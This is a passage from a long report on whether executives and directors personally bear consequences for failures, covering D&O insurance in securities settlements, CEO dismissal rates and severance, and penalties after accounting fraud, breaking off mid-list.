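The investors' lawyers typically receive 25 to 30 per cent of whatever they recover, and nothing if they lose. Correia and Klausner point out in *Are Securities Class Actions “Supplemental” to SEC Enforcement?* that these lawyers have no financial reason to care who pays. Money from an insurer is worth as much to them as money from the chief executive, and is much easier to collect.

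Insurers have reasons to accept a settlement, even though their exposure stops at the policy limit and a trial might prove the fraud that would free them from paying. Policies typically forbid the insurer to withhold consent unreasonably, and an insurer that blocks a sensible settlement may have to pay the whole judgment if the defendants lose, even above the limit. It also has to keep paying for the defence while the case continues. Insurers that often fight their customers also lose business.

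Defendants normally deny wrongdoing in the settlement. No court finds fraud, so the insurance policy's fraud exclusion does not apply, and no court finds bad faith, so the company can still indemnify its officers in a securities class action. The exclusion does give insurers bargaining power, and they tend to pay a smaller share when a regulator has also brought a case, but the accused person rarely has to pay because of it.

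### Thirteen cases in twenty-five years

Black and colleagues looked for every case between 1980 and the end of 2005, excluding insider trading, in which an outside director of a listed American company had personally paid damages, a settlement or legal fees. They searched court decisions, regulators' announcements and the press, but public records could not answer the question because settlement documents often leave unclear who paid, sometimes deliberately. So they also telephoned people who would know, interviewing senior partners at 24 law firms that sue companies and 67 that mainly defend companies or their insurers, as well as executives at eight insurers and seven insurance brokers. Quite often someone remembered a director paying, but the researchers then learned from another source that insurance had covered it or that the person had really been a manager.

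They found 13 cases. Ten involved what they call oversight failures, which include careless decisions such as the sale of Trans Union. Two involved disloyalty, and one concerned the directors' own stock options. Only the Trans Union directors paid after a trial, and they paid little. Pritzker's side covered the damages above the company's $10 million of insurance and asked the directors to donate a tenth of that amount to charity, about $135,000 each. Van Gorkom paid the shares of several directors who would have struggled to afford it.

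A jury in a securities suit had awarded damages against an outside director only once since 1980. That director was the founder of an investment bank that had invested in MiniScribe, a disk drive maker, and the bank paid on his behalf.

Several of the other cases involved small companies with inadequate insurance or none at all. Ramtek, a computer graphics company, had no insurance at a time when some Silicon Valley companies hoped that going without would make them less likely to be sued. Two of its directors paid $300,000 between them, plus legal fees. Baldwin-United sold directors' and officers' insurance but had none itself, so its directors had to pay their own lawyers. Black and colleagues call this "can't afford to win", because an uninsured director who did nothing wrong may lose less money by settling than by winning at trial.

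The best-known payments came in 2005, when twelve outside directors of WorldCom, a telecommunications company, paid $24.75 million of their own money. The company had collapsed in 2002 after its managers falsified the accounts by billions of dollars. Investigators found no evidence that the outside directors knew, but they described an audit committee so passive that it would probably have missed all but "the most flagrant and open financial fraud". Eleven of the directors reportedly paid a fifth of their combined wealth, not counting main homes and retirement accounts, and the chairman paid a larger share of his. The company's insurers added $35 million. All the defendants together, including the banks that had sold WorldCom's bonds, paid more than $6 billion, so the directors' own money was about 0.4 per cent of what investors received.

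Ten outside directors of Enron paid $13 million to settle with investors, a tenth of what they had received from selling Enron shares while the fraud was inflating the price. They paid another $1.5 million in a case that the US Department of Labor brought over the employees' retirement plans.

Alan Hevesi, the New York State official whose pension fund led the WorldCom suit, promised to hold directors "personally liable if they allow management" to commit fraud. Many commentators expected other pension funds to follow. Black and colleagues disagreed, because they thought a plaintiff could force such payments only in what they called a perfect storm, where three conditions hold together:

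1. The company is insolvent, and the likely damages exceed what it and its insurers can pay.
2. The claim against the directors is strong. In practice this usually means that the company sold shares or bonds using a misleading document, because directors are then liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care to check it. Other securities claims require proof of intent or extreme recklessness.
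3. Some of the people to blame are rich enough for a trial to bring in more than it costs.

When these conditions are absent, a plaintiff who demands the directors' own money has to reject a good offer from the company and its insurers. Rejecting it would harm the investors the plaintiff represents, and the directors' lawyers know this.

Later events fit this account fairly well. Peregrine Systems, a software company, had gone bankrupt after an accounting fraud. Its insurers disputed coverage, and its founder, a board member, was wealthy. The 13 cases include Peregrine because its directors were already paying legal fees. Mondaq (2009) reports that six former directors settled for $55.95 million, much of which was expected to come from personal assets. If even half of it did, they paid more than the WorldCom directors.

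The search probably missed a few cases. The researchers learned of three of the 13 only from people who would not name the company, and other directors may have paid without it becoming public. Even several times as many cases would be a tiny fraction of the thousands of suits.

Outside directors seem just as unlikely to pay in other countries. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors* (Cheffins, Black and Klausner, 2005) compared the United States with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan. The law and the risk of losing or settling a suit differed greatly, but in all seven countries directors very rarely paid anything themselves. The comparison is more than twenty years old.

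### How often officers pay

Officers do not often pay, but they pay more often than outside directors, as one would expect, since they run the company and often write the statements that investors complain about.

*How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013) covers 652 securities class actions filed between 2006 and 2010, of which 253 had settled. Insurers paid the whole settlement in 58 per cent of cases, part of it in 28 per cent and nothing in 15 per cent. These figures are rounded and cover about four-fifths of the settlements. Officers contributed in 2 per cent of settlements, which works out at five cases. Their payments ranged from $25,000 to $30 million, with a median of $600,000. No outside director paid anything. About 18 per cent of the suits were still going on, so the final number of payments may be higher.

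Payments had been more common in suits filed from 2000 to 2005, which include the WorldCom and Enron suits. Related studies by two of the same researchers show when individuals are most at risk. Klausner and Hegland compared bankrupt companies with solvent ones, and Correia and Klausner looked at cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had penalised individuals for the same conduct.

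| Suits filed | Who paid personally | Share of settlements | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | An officer | 5.45% | Klausner and colleagues |
| 2000–2005 | An outside director | 2% (13 of 660) | Klausner and colleagues |
| 2006–2010 | An officer | 2% | Klausner and colleagues |
| 2006–2010 | An outside director | None | Klausner and colleagues |
| 2000–2010, solvent company | Any individual | 3% | Klausner and Hegland |
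| 2000–2010, bankrupt company | Any individual | 11% | Klausner and Hegland |
| 2000–2011 | Any individual | 4.9% (43 of 878) | Correia and Klausner |
| 2000–2011, SEC had penalised individuals | Any individual | 12% (24 of 196) | Correia and Klausner |

Nobody seems to have published a count for suits filed after 2011. Insurance, settlement sizes and plaintiffs' tactics may have changed since then, so these rates are only a rough guide to the present.

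Officers seldom pay investors even when the SEC penalizes the same conduct. Klausner and colleagues also examined 65 pairs of cases in which investors and the SEC pursued the same defendants for the same conduct. In 60 pairs the SEC imposed serious penalties, either fines or bans on running listed companies, but an officer paid into the investors' settlement in only five of those 60. The evidence in the other 55 was evidently strong enough for a regulator to act, so the better explanation for officers not paying is that the company and its insurers were there to pay, rather than that the accusations were weak.

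Correia and Klausner argue that when the company or its insurer pays, shareholders are in effect paying other shareholders. The company's current owners bear the cost, directly or through higher premiums, and many of them are the same pension and investment funds that receive the settlement. An investor who bought at the inflated price and has since sold does gain, but shareholders as a group recover little from the people who misled them.

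The company and its insurers pay the investors, and they could still do so if a machine had made the decision. This weakens the accountability objection as far as compensation goes. But investors might find it harder to win, because most securities claims require proof that someone at the company meant to mislead them or was extremely reckless.

Settlement records also leave out suits that nobody filed. A lawyer who works for a share of the recovery has little reason to take a case in which the loss is small, the evidence is hard to find or the company has neither cash nor insurance, so some wronged investors get nothing.

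### A $20 million settlement

Investors filed 207 federal securities suits in 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Litigation 2025 Year-End Update*. Settlements have been growing. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* (2026) counts 39 in the first half of 2026, worth $2.2 billion, with a median of $20.0 million. The median was $17.6 million in 2025 and $13.0 million from 2017 to 2025, in 2026 dollars. In cases alleging ordinary securities fraud, the median settlement in early 2026 was 5.4 per cent of investors' losses as their lawyers would typically estimate them, which may well be more than investors actually lost.

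Suppose a solvent company tells investors that a new product is selling well when it is not. The share price falls when the truth comes out, and investors sue the company, its chief executive and its finance chief. Three years later the case settles for $20 million, by which time the defence has cost $7 million. The company has a retention of $5 million and $30 million of insurance, which it bought in three layers of $10 million from different insurers. The total cost of $27 million divides as follows:

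| Who pays | Defence lawyers | Settlement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company (retention) | $5 million | – | $5 million |
| First insurer | $2 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| Second insurer | – | $10 million | $10 million |
| Third insurer | – | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chief executive and finance chief | – | – | $0 |

The investors' lawyers take $5 million to $6 million of the settlement and the investors share the rest. If the company had bought only the first layer of insurance, it would have paid the other $12 million itself, and the two officers would still have paid nothing.

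The published rates suggest that at least one officer pays some money in 2 to 5.45 per cent of such settlements. The chance that a particular officer pays is lower, because two or more officers are usually defendants and the rates count a settlement if any of them paid. As a share of all suits filed, including those later dismissed, the rates are 0.77 to 3.48 per cent.

The officers would be much worse off if the company were bankrupt. If it had failed with $10 million of insurance, only $3 million would be left for a settlement after the same $7 million in legal fees, and the investors' lawyers would start to ask what the chief executive owns. Individuals paid in about one in nine settlements involving bankrupt companies.

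The officers would probably still feel that the suit had hurt them. They would have spent three years handing over emails, answering lawyers' questions and worrying about a trial that could ruin them. Black and colleagues consider the time, the aggravation and the possible damage to reputation the main threats to outside directors who perform poorly. Settlement records don't measure any of these.

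### Derivative settlements and the Meta case

Derivative suits should be a better test of personal accountability than class actions, because they usually target a company's leaders and not the company itself. *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (Bulan, Davis and Hingorani, 2026) covers derivative suits that accompanied securities class actions over the same events. Of the 164 that settled in connection with class actions resolved between 2019 and mid-2026, 125 (76 per cent) paid nothing beyond the shareholders' lawyers' fees, which had a median of $0.8 million. Among the rest, the median payment was $9.2 million.

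Companies usually get a promise of reform instead, which was part of 93 per cent of the settlements. Typical examples are more independent directors, a stronger audit committee or better protection for whistleblowers. Some of these reforms may be valuable, but others may be a cheap way for both sides' lawyers to end a weak case, and the settlement figures don't show which are which. The study also leaves out derivative suits that had no accompanying class action.

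The case against the leaders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, was far larger. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had secretly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, fined the company a record $5 billion over its handling of privacy. Shareholders brought an oversight claim in Delaware, alleging that the directors had let Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, run an illegal data-harvesting business. They also accused Zuckerberg of trading on inside information. The defendants denied the allegations and blamed Cambridge Analytica for deceiving the company.

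The shareholders wanted $8 billion from Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers. The trial was scheduled to last eight days, but the parties announced a settlement on the second day, 17 July 2025. The terms came out later. KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports that the defendants agreed to pay Meta $190 million, about 2.4 per cent of the sum demanded. The board also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers.

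The whole $190 million came from directors' and officers' insurance. A company is not allowed to cover the settlement of a derivative suit itself, and side A insurance exists for such cases. Companies normally buy this insurance, so Meta had probably paid the premiums on the policies that compensated it. The shareholders' lawyers said they would ask for up to 30 per cent of the settlement and $4.8 million in expenses. If they received the full amount, Meta would keep about $128 million, less than 3 per cent of the fine.

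The settlement also ended the trial before Zuckerberg, Sandberg and several well-known directors could testify. One of the investors' lawyers said the settlement had sent "a clear message" that even the most powerful directors must take oversight seriously. It may have, and the new policies may help. But the defendants did not have to pay any of the $190 million themselves, and the court never decided whether they had ignored the warnings.

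## How often chief executives and directors are removed

The most likely consequence for a failing chief executive is losing the job. The board can dismiss a chief executive for ordinary bad results, without going to court or proving wrongdoing. Researchers who count only departures that look like dismissals find that American boards remove 2 to 3 per cent of chief executives a year, while those who count every departure that poor results seem to have caused find 4 to 6 per cent. Directors are much less likely to be removed. These figures come from records of departures, which seldom give the real reason for leaving.

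### Which departures count as dismissals

An American listed company has to announce its chief executive's departure within four business days, but it does not have to give a reason. About 31 per cent of announcements between 2017 and 2025 gave none, according to *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), an annual count by exechange, a firm that researches executive departures. Both sides usually prefer a departure to look voluntary, because the board avoids a dispute and the executive has a better chance of getting another job.

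In August 2024, for example, Starbucks announced that its chief executive, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down" with immediate effect. The share price had fallen by more than 20 per cent during his 17 months in charge. A day later the company told the SEC that it had terminated him "without cause". Someone relying only on the announcement might have counted his departure as a resignation.

Most researchers sort departures with rules that the finance scholar Robert Parrino published in 1997. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, describe how they apply them:

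1. A departure is forced if the press reports that the company fired or ousted the chief executive, or that the chief executive left under pressure or over policy differences.
2. Any other departure of a chief executive under 60 is also forced, unless the stated reason is death, poor health or another job. A retirement is forced if the chief executive announced it less than six months ahead.
3. A departure labelled forced under step 2 becomes voluntary again if the press convincingly explains it by reasons unrelated to the company, or if the chief executive stays on as chairman.

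With these rules, Jenter and Lewellen classified 619 departures as forced and 1,941 as voluntary, in data covering about 20,400 years of chief executives' service between 1993 and 2010. Forced departures were 24 per cent of the total, and about 3 per cent of chief executives were forced out each year. Earlier studies typically found that 13 to 21 per cent of departures were forced.

The rules miss many dismissals, mainly because of the age limit. If a board tells a 63-year-old chief executive to go and lets them announce their retirement, the departure counts as voluntary unless a journalist finds out. Jenter and Lewellen cite a study of confidential board minutes that found dismissals that could not be identified from public sources. The rules also count some voluntary departures as forced, such as when a 50-year-old suddenly resigns out of boredom and gives no reason. But the missed dismissals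 seem to outnumber these errors. Departures classified as voluntary are twice as common at the worst-performing companies as at the best, which would be odd if they were all ordinary retirements.

### Taylor's estimate of boards' reluctance

In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the finance professor Lucian Taylor examined departures at large American companies between 1970 and 2006, using Wall Street Journal stories and rules similar to Parrino's. About 2 per cent of chief executives lost their jobs involuntarily each year. The rate alone doesn't show whether boards dismiss too few, since they might have chosen well and have little reason to dismiss anyone, so Taylor built a model of the decision to dismiss.

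In Taylor's model, a board cannot observe a chief executive's ability, so each year it judges that ability from the company's profits and other signs, such as changes in market share. It then compares the incumbent with an untested replacement. Suppose a replacement would probably add $150 million to the company's value, and the change would cost $50 million in severance, search fees and disruption. A board acting only for shareholders would make the change, so a board that keeps the incumbent is behaving as if the change cost more than $150 million. Taylor applied this reasoning to the low rate of dismissals and concluded that the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million.

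That figure is a minimum. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of Taylor's business school, reports an average estimate of about $1.3 billion, of which only $300 million is a real cost to the company. The remaining $1 billion reflects things that make directors reluctant to dismiss a chief executive but cost shareholders nothing, such as the stress of the process or the loss of a friend. Taylor calls this entrenchment. In Taylor's model, boards without it would dismiss 13 per cent of chief executives a year.

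Dismissing more chief executives would bring shareholders a modest gain, a one-time rise of about 3 per cent in the value of their companies. Boards already remove the worst ones, so most of the additional dismissals would involve people who were "bad but not horrible." Bad chief executives would still do some damage before the board noticed, and companies would have to pay for more changes of leadership. Shareholders might even lose if talented people avoided such an insecure job, and Taylor points out that shareholders may knowingly accept a friendly board to attract a good candidate.

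Taylor also found less entrenchment after 1990, and almost none among the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of 500 leading American companies. If that is right, the biggest companies dismiss about as many chief executives as their shareholders should want. Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011) compares the 2 per cent of chief executives fired each year with a 1999 finding that 15.5 per cent of mutual fund managers lose their jobs involuntarily each year. The comparison is only suggestive, since an investor can check a fund's return against the market every day, while a chief executive's contribution is much harder to isolate.

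A more serious problem is that the $200 million estimate depends on the 2 per cent dismissal rate. If press reports reveal only half of all dismissals, boards are less reluctant to dismiss chief executives than Taylor's model implies, and the estimate is too high.

### Departures that poor performance caused

Jenter and Lewellen estimate performance-induced turnover, the departures that would not have happened if the company had done well. This way they don't have to decide which chief executives were forced out. They reason that some chief executives leave every year whatever the results, because they are old or ill or want to do something else. Departures at the most successful companies are probably nearly all of this kind. If chief executives leave more often at less successful companies, poor performance probably caused the excess.

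Suppose researchers rank 1,000 chief executives by their companies' share returns over three years, measured against the industry, and divide them into five groups of 200. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Share returns | Left during the year | Excess over best group | Labelled forced | Labelled voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fifth | 16 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Second fifth | 18 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
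| Middle fifth | 22 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Fourth fifth | 26 | 10 | 7 | 19 |
| Worst fifth | 38 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| All | 120 | 40 | 30 | 90 |

Sixteen people left the best-performing group, so about 16 would have left each of the other groups regardless of performance. That accounts for 80 of the 120 departures across the five groups, and poor performance caused the other 40, or a third. Press reports identify only 30 departures as forced. The performance-related departures they miss are counted as voluntary, and voluntary departures rise from 14 in the best group to 25 in the worst.

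A small correction is needed because some people would have left for both reasons in the same year. If T is the departure rate in a group and B is the rate in the best group, the performance-induced rate is (T − B) / (1 − B). In the worst group, this is (0.19 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or 12 per cent. Across all five groups, the correction raises the total from 40 to about 43, which is 36 per cent of departures.

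The real data, which cover 2,727 departures between 1993 and 2011, look much like the invented ones. About 8 per cent of chief executives left each year in the best tenth of companies, and about 18 per cent in the worst tenth. The same calculation gives a performance-induced rate of 4.4 per cent a year, or 38 per cent of all departures. This is probably too low, since it assumes that nobody in the best tenth left because of performance. Jenter and Lewellen's statistical model, which drops that assumption, gives 6.4 per cent a year, or 55 per cent of departures. They summarise the share as close to half, compared with the 20 per cent that earlier researchers labelled forced.

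Some of the difference comes from chief executives who were tired of failing and left before anyone asked them to, rather than from hidden dismissals. This hardly matters to the company, since someone else takes over either way, but it does matter for accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires that somebody judge the executive. Many of those who resign early, though, presumably do so because they expect the board to act. The true rate of dismissal for poor performance therefore probably lies between the 3 per cent that Parrino's rules identify and the 6.4 per cent of the higher estimate.

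Both figures are averages, and the risk is higher for chief executives who perform badly. At companies near the bottom of the ranking, the performance-induced rate is 12 to 13 per cent a year. But even in the worst tenth, about 81 per cent of chief executives are still in office a year later.

When deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive, boards also give results from three years earlier about a third of the weight of last year's, and they mostly ignore anything older. A chief executive whose mistake takes six years to show may therefore never be held accountable for it, and a successor may be dismissed instead.

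Long service protects chief executives less than earlier research suggested. Forced departures, as defined by Parrino's rules, fall from 4.6 per cent in a chief executive's second year to 1 per cent after the sixteenth. Scholars used to read this as growing entrenchment, but performance-induced departures fall only from 7 to 5.3 per cent. Long-serving chief executives look safer than they are largely because most are over 60, so researchers count their departures as retirements.

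### Dismissal for bad luck

To judge a chief executive's decisions fairly, a board would ignore whatever the chief executive could not control. When a collapse in the oil price hurts every oil company, for example, a fair board would ask whether its own company did worse than the others. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO turnover and relative performance evaluation*, tested whether boards do this, using 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009, of which they classified 875 as forced.

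One study split each company's share return into a part shared with its industry and a part specific to the company. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of a forced departure, whereas it would have had no effect if boards had fully allowed for industry conditions. A fall in the whole stock market had a similar but smaller effect. Boards made some allowance for conditions outside the company, but too little.

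The effect was much larger for chief executives who were already doing worse than their rivals. Weak chief executives often keep their jobs in a boom and lose them in a slump, while strong ones are fairly safe in both. Jenter and Kanaan suggest that this may be sensible if a slump reveals weaknesses that good times hide, or requires different skills. In an industry with only a few companies, a chief executive's decisions may also have harmed the rivals. Directors may instead be blaming chief executives for bad luck.

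Fee, Hadlock and colleagues think an industry's own results may not affect whether its chief executives are dismissed. In *Luck and CEO Turnover*, they studied nearly all departures from American listed companies since 1990. They agree that poor results relative to the industry make a departure more likely, whatever the method. But they found an effect of the industry's own results only with a particular combination of choices, which included relying on press reports to identify dismissals and giving extreme results a lot of weight. Reporters may be quicker to describe a departure as a dismissal when an industry is in trouble, in which case the bias is in the press reports rather than in boards' decisions.

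This is a strong objection because the "forced" label is so unreliable, and it is not established that boards dismiss executives for industry downturns. Fee and colleagues also argue that the vast majority of departures are involuntary, since even the quiet ones tend to follow poor results and lead to poor job prospects. That is a larger share than Jenter and Lewellen's estimates support, because about half of the departures in their data would have happened regardless of performance.

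Comparing a company with its rivals does not remove luck altogether. A factory fire or a failed drug trial affects one company but not the rest of its industry, and directors cannot tell from the share price alone whether anyone made a mistake.

### After a bad acquisition

Acquisitions are the clearest test of whether executives answer for bad judgment. The chief executive usually proposes the deal, the date is known, and the buyer's share price immediately reflects investors' opinion of it. The law offers almost no remedy for a bad but honest deal, as the $6 billion loss showed, so if a chief executive suffers for one, it will normally be because the board acted.

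*CEO Turnover after Acquisitions* (Lehn and Zhao, 2006) followed 714 acquisitions from 1990 to 1998. Within five years, 47 per cent of the buyers' chief executives had lost their jobs. Boards replaced 27 per cent of all the chief executives, 16 per cent left when another company took over theirs, and 4 per cent left when their company went bankrupt.

The 47 per cent who left within five years of an acquisition is close to what normal turnover would produce. Jenter and Lewellen found that 11.7 per cent of chief executives leave in an average year, and at that rate about 46 per cent would be gone after five years. The overall figure is therefore not evidence of accountability, but the link between departures and the quality of the deal is. The worse investors reacted to the acquisition, the more likely the chief executive was to leave, and this link was statistically significant. Whether the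 buyer paid in cash or shares made no significant difference, and neither did the way the company was governed.

Directors have normally approved the company's acquisitions, so dismissing the chief executive over a bad one means admitting their own mistake. But another company can take over the business and replace its managers without the board's cooperation.

There is little newer work on the question. *Does Writing Down Goodwill Imperil a CEO's Job?*, a later paper, examines whether boards dismiss chief executives after the company admits in its accounts that an acquisition was worth less than it paid. It notes that researchers have rarely studied how acquisitions affect chief executives' jobs, and cites Lehn and Zhao as a notable exception. *Does Firing a CEO Pay Off?* (2018) compares the deals of dismissed chief executives with those of their successors. On average, the buyer's market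 value fell by 0.88 per cent when the company announced a predecessor's deal and rose by 1.59 per cent when it announced a successor's. This fits the view that boards dismiss chief executives who make bad acquisitions, but the study starts from those who were dismissed, so it doesn't show how many others made equally bad deals and stayed.

Hewlett-Packard's board forced out its chief executive, Carly Fiorina, in 2005, reportedly in large part because the purchase of the company's rival Compaq, which she had agreed in 2001, seemed to have failed. The shares rose 6.9 per cent on the day of her removal. The merged business did well under the next chief executive, Mark Hurd, so the purchase may have been a reasonable decision that Fiorina carried out badly, or one that simply needed more time.

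### The position in 2025 and 2026

Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* counts 234 chief executive departures in 2025 among companies in leading stock indices around the world, a record and 16 per cent more than the year before. The departing chief executives had served an average of 7.1 years, down from 8.3 in 2021. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) counts 168 new chief executives among 1,500 American companies, the most since 2010. Neither total separates dismissals from retirements. Both firms earn money by finding new chief executives, which may bias their claims that boards are impatient.

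exechange does try to separate them. It tracks the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest companies on American stock markets, and scores each departure from 0 to 10 for signs of pressure. The signs include short notice, short tenure, a weak share price, an unusual age for leaving, no clear successor and lukewarm praise in the announcement. A score of 8 or more counts as forced. By this measure 39.8 per cent of departures in 2025 were forced, compared with a record 41.6 per cent in 2024 and 18.7 per cent in 2017.

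Other counts are far lower. For 2022 exechange reports 32.4 per cent, but PwC's *CEO succession planning* finds that only four of the 56 chief executives who resigned from S&P 500 companies that year (7 per cent) did so under pressure. The S&P 500 includes only large companies, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the two firms require different amounts of evidence. A count of openly acknowledged pressure will be too low. exechange's score can overcount, because a capable person who leaves a struggling company abruptly for private reasons could easily reach 8. The score also treats the share price as a sign of pressure, so using the results to show that boards punish poor performance would be circular.

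The share of departures that are forced also differs from a chief executive's risk of being forced out in a given year. In 2024, exechange counted 134 forced departures among roughly 3,000 companies, so about 4.5 per cent of chief executives were forced out, up from 1.6 per cent in 2017. The 2024 rate is close to Jenter and Lewellen's lower estimate. A high forced share is not new either. The share of departures worldwide that were forced rose from one in eight in 1995 to nearly one in three in 2006, according to strategy+business.

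The Conference Board, a business research organisation, ranks companies by their total return to shareholders over one year. *CEO Succession Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (Tonello, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) reports that 45 per cent of the Russell 3000 companies that changed chief executive in 2024 came from the worst-performing quarter, up from 30 per cent in 2017. If performance made no difference, the figure would be 25 per cent.

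In 2025 poor performance still roughly doubled the chance that a chief executive would leave a Russell 3000 company, but the link seemed almost to disappear among the largest companies. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) gives a departure rate of 18 per cent for the worst-performing quarter of the Russell 3000 and about 9 per cent for the others. In the S&P 500 the worst-performing quarter had a rate of 14 per cent and the rest had 12 per cent, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The S&P 500 figures are weak evidence of a change, because a quarter of the index is only 125 companies, and two percentage points amount to two or three people. One year's return is also a cruder measure than the three years that Jenter and Lewellen used.

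These organisations report different trends. Russell Reynolds Associates found that chief executive departures in technology halved in 2025, from 40 to 20, while Spencer Stuart found that changes in technology, media and telecommunications nearly doubled, from 18 to 33. Russell Reynolds counted companies around the world and Spencer Stuart counted American ones, and they defined the sector differently. The Conference Board reports that the average tenure of departing chief executives rose in the S&P 500, while Spencer Stuart reports that it fell in the S&P 1500. Differences of a few points between such reports therefore mean very little.

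Activist investors, who buy a stake in a company to demand changes, have become an important source of pressure on chief executives. Barclays research quoted by Russell Reynolds Associates found that 32 chief executives resigned within a year of an activist campaign in 2025, up from 27 in 2024 and 24 in 2023. Jenter and Lewellen estimate that an activist's arrival raises the yearly rate of performance-induced departures from 6.3 to 11.9 per cent at companies with the same share performance. Some of those chief executives would probably have left anyway, since activists choose companies that already have problems. Still, a shareholder who owns 5 per cent of a company and complains publicly seems to achieve more than most lawsuits do.

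### Directors

Shareholders usually elect directors every year, but the elections are seldom contested. The board nominates one candidate for each seat. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate needs only one vote, and shareholders who object can only withhold theirs.

Most large companies have replaced plurality voting with a rule that a candidate needs a majority of the votes cast. Under Delaware law, however, a director who loses remains in office until a successor takes the seat or the director resigns. Companies therefore usually require the losing director to offer a resignation, which the other directors may refuse. They often refuse, arguing that the director has valuable experience or that shareholders were objecting to something else, such as executives' pay. Investors' groups call directors who stay after losing "zombie directors".

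In a typical year, fewer than one in a hundred director candidates at American listed companies fails to win a majority, and most of those who fail keep their seats. The vote may still have some influence, because a board that expects a bad result can change its policy or quietly replace the candidate beforehand. Even so, a director who attends meetings and avoids scandal has very little to fear from shareholders.

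Directors are more likely to lose their seats in contested elections. An activist investor can nominate rival candidates, and since 2022 American shareholders have been able to choose among both sides' candidates on a single voting form. But only a small minority of companies face such a contest in any year, and many of those settle by giving the activist a seat or two.

Boards change slowly as a result. In 2025 only 8.6 per cent of directors were newly elected, down from a peak of 9.6 per cent in 2019 and 2021, according to Conference Board figures reported by ESG Dive. At that pace a board would take nearly twelve years to replace itself. Most of the change comes from retirement, term limits and people moving on, so shareholders or colleagues must remove directors for poor work at a much lower rate. No one seems to have measured that rate reliably, because a director who is not nominated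 again just disappears from the list of nominees.

### What dismissal costs the executive

A dismissed chief executive normally receives severance pay. The usual exception is termination for cause, which contracts typically limit to dishonesty, fraud, embezzlement or a breach of the company's code of conduct. exechange describes such terminations as extremely rare, partly because the executive may sue and the company would have to prove its case. Paying too much for a rival or misjudging the market does not count as cause, so an executive who fails honestly keeps the severance. In the cases described earlier, Disney paid Michael Ovitz and Citigroup paid its departing chief executive large sums, and no one had proved misconduct by either man.

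Dismissed executives also keep the shares they have already earned. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes. His terms were harsher than usual: he received no severance and gave up share awards worth about $14.6 million. He still left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

A chief executive's shares lose value when the company does badly. Suppose a chief executive earns $3 million a year in salary and bonus and owns $50 million of the company's shares. The chief executive overpays for a competitor, the share price drops by 30 per cent and the board ends the contract without cause. The executive leaves with shares worth $35 million and, under a common formula of twice salary and bonus, $6 million in severance, for a total of $41 million. The $15 million loss on the shares is a real penalty for a bad decision,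 but it comes from owning them and would have been the same if the board had done nothing.

The lasting harm of dismissal is to the executive's career. Knowledge at Wharton reports, from earlier research that Taylor cites, that when dismissed chief executives go on to run another company, it is on average 90 per cent smaller and pays them much less. This average leaves out those who find no such job. For a person of 50, the loss of income and standing could be very large. But Spencer Stuart puts the average age of departing chief executives at 61.8, and for someone of that age with enough money to retire, dismissal may mean only some embarrassment and the loss of a few more years in the post.

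## Penalties and careers after fraud or scandal

The popular picture of executive accountability is much more accurate for misconduct than for bad judgment. When American regulators name a manager as responsible for false accounts, that person nearly always loses their job, usually loses money and sometimes goes to prison. But regulators name only a few hundred people a year, and most corporate fraud probably goes undetected.

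### Managers whom regulators accuse

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, tracked the 2,206 people whom the SEC or the Department of Justice held responsible for misleading accounts in 788 enforcement actions between January 1978 and September 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93 per cent had lost their jobs, and most had been openly fired. Twenty-eight per cent faced criminal charges, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years. Many also paid SEC fines, lost money on their shares or were barred from certain jobs.

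The 93 per cent should be compared with normal turnover, because enforcement took 57 months on average and nearly half of chief executives would normally have left in that time anyway. The open dismissals are stronger evidence of punishment, since boards usually prefer a departure to look voluntary. Managers were also more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct had cost shareholders more, which suggests that companies were reacting to the misconduct itself.

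Earlier researchers found milder consequences, partly because they counted only departures after the fraud became public and so missed managers who had already left. Karpoff, Lee and Martin counted departures from the start of the misrepresentation until 90 days after the last official proceeding. According to notes to their reprinted article (2014), 402 of the 1,433 executives in the data joined the company after the misrepresentation had begun.

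The older method could also overcount the executives who lost their jobs because of fraud. The SEC published a case about false accounts at a Japanese subsidiary of Boston Scientific, a medical device maker, but disciplined nobody because the company had corrected the problem promptly. The company's founder stepped down as chief executive around the same time, apparently for unrelated reasons, and the older method would have attributed his departure to the fraud.

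### Executives who came out ahead

*Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) compared what executives gained from misconduct with what they lost when it was discovered. The study covered 499 executives at 227 companies and misconduct from 2003 to 2015. The SEC had alleged fraud at only 27 of the companies, and investors had brought class actions alleging fraud at another 100. The remaining 100 had restated (corrected) their published accounts without facing a class action or an official case. For the last two groups, the researchers chose the companies whose shares had fallen most.

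They counted these as gains:

- bonuses and other performance pay for the years of the misconduct;
- profits from selling shares and options before anyone found out;
- the rise in value of the shares the executive kept.

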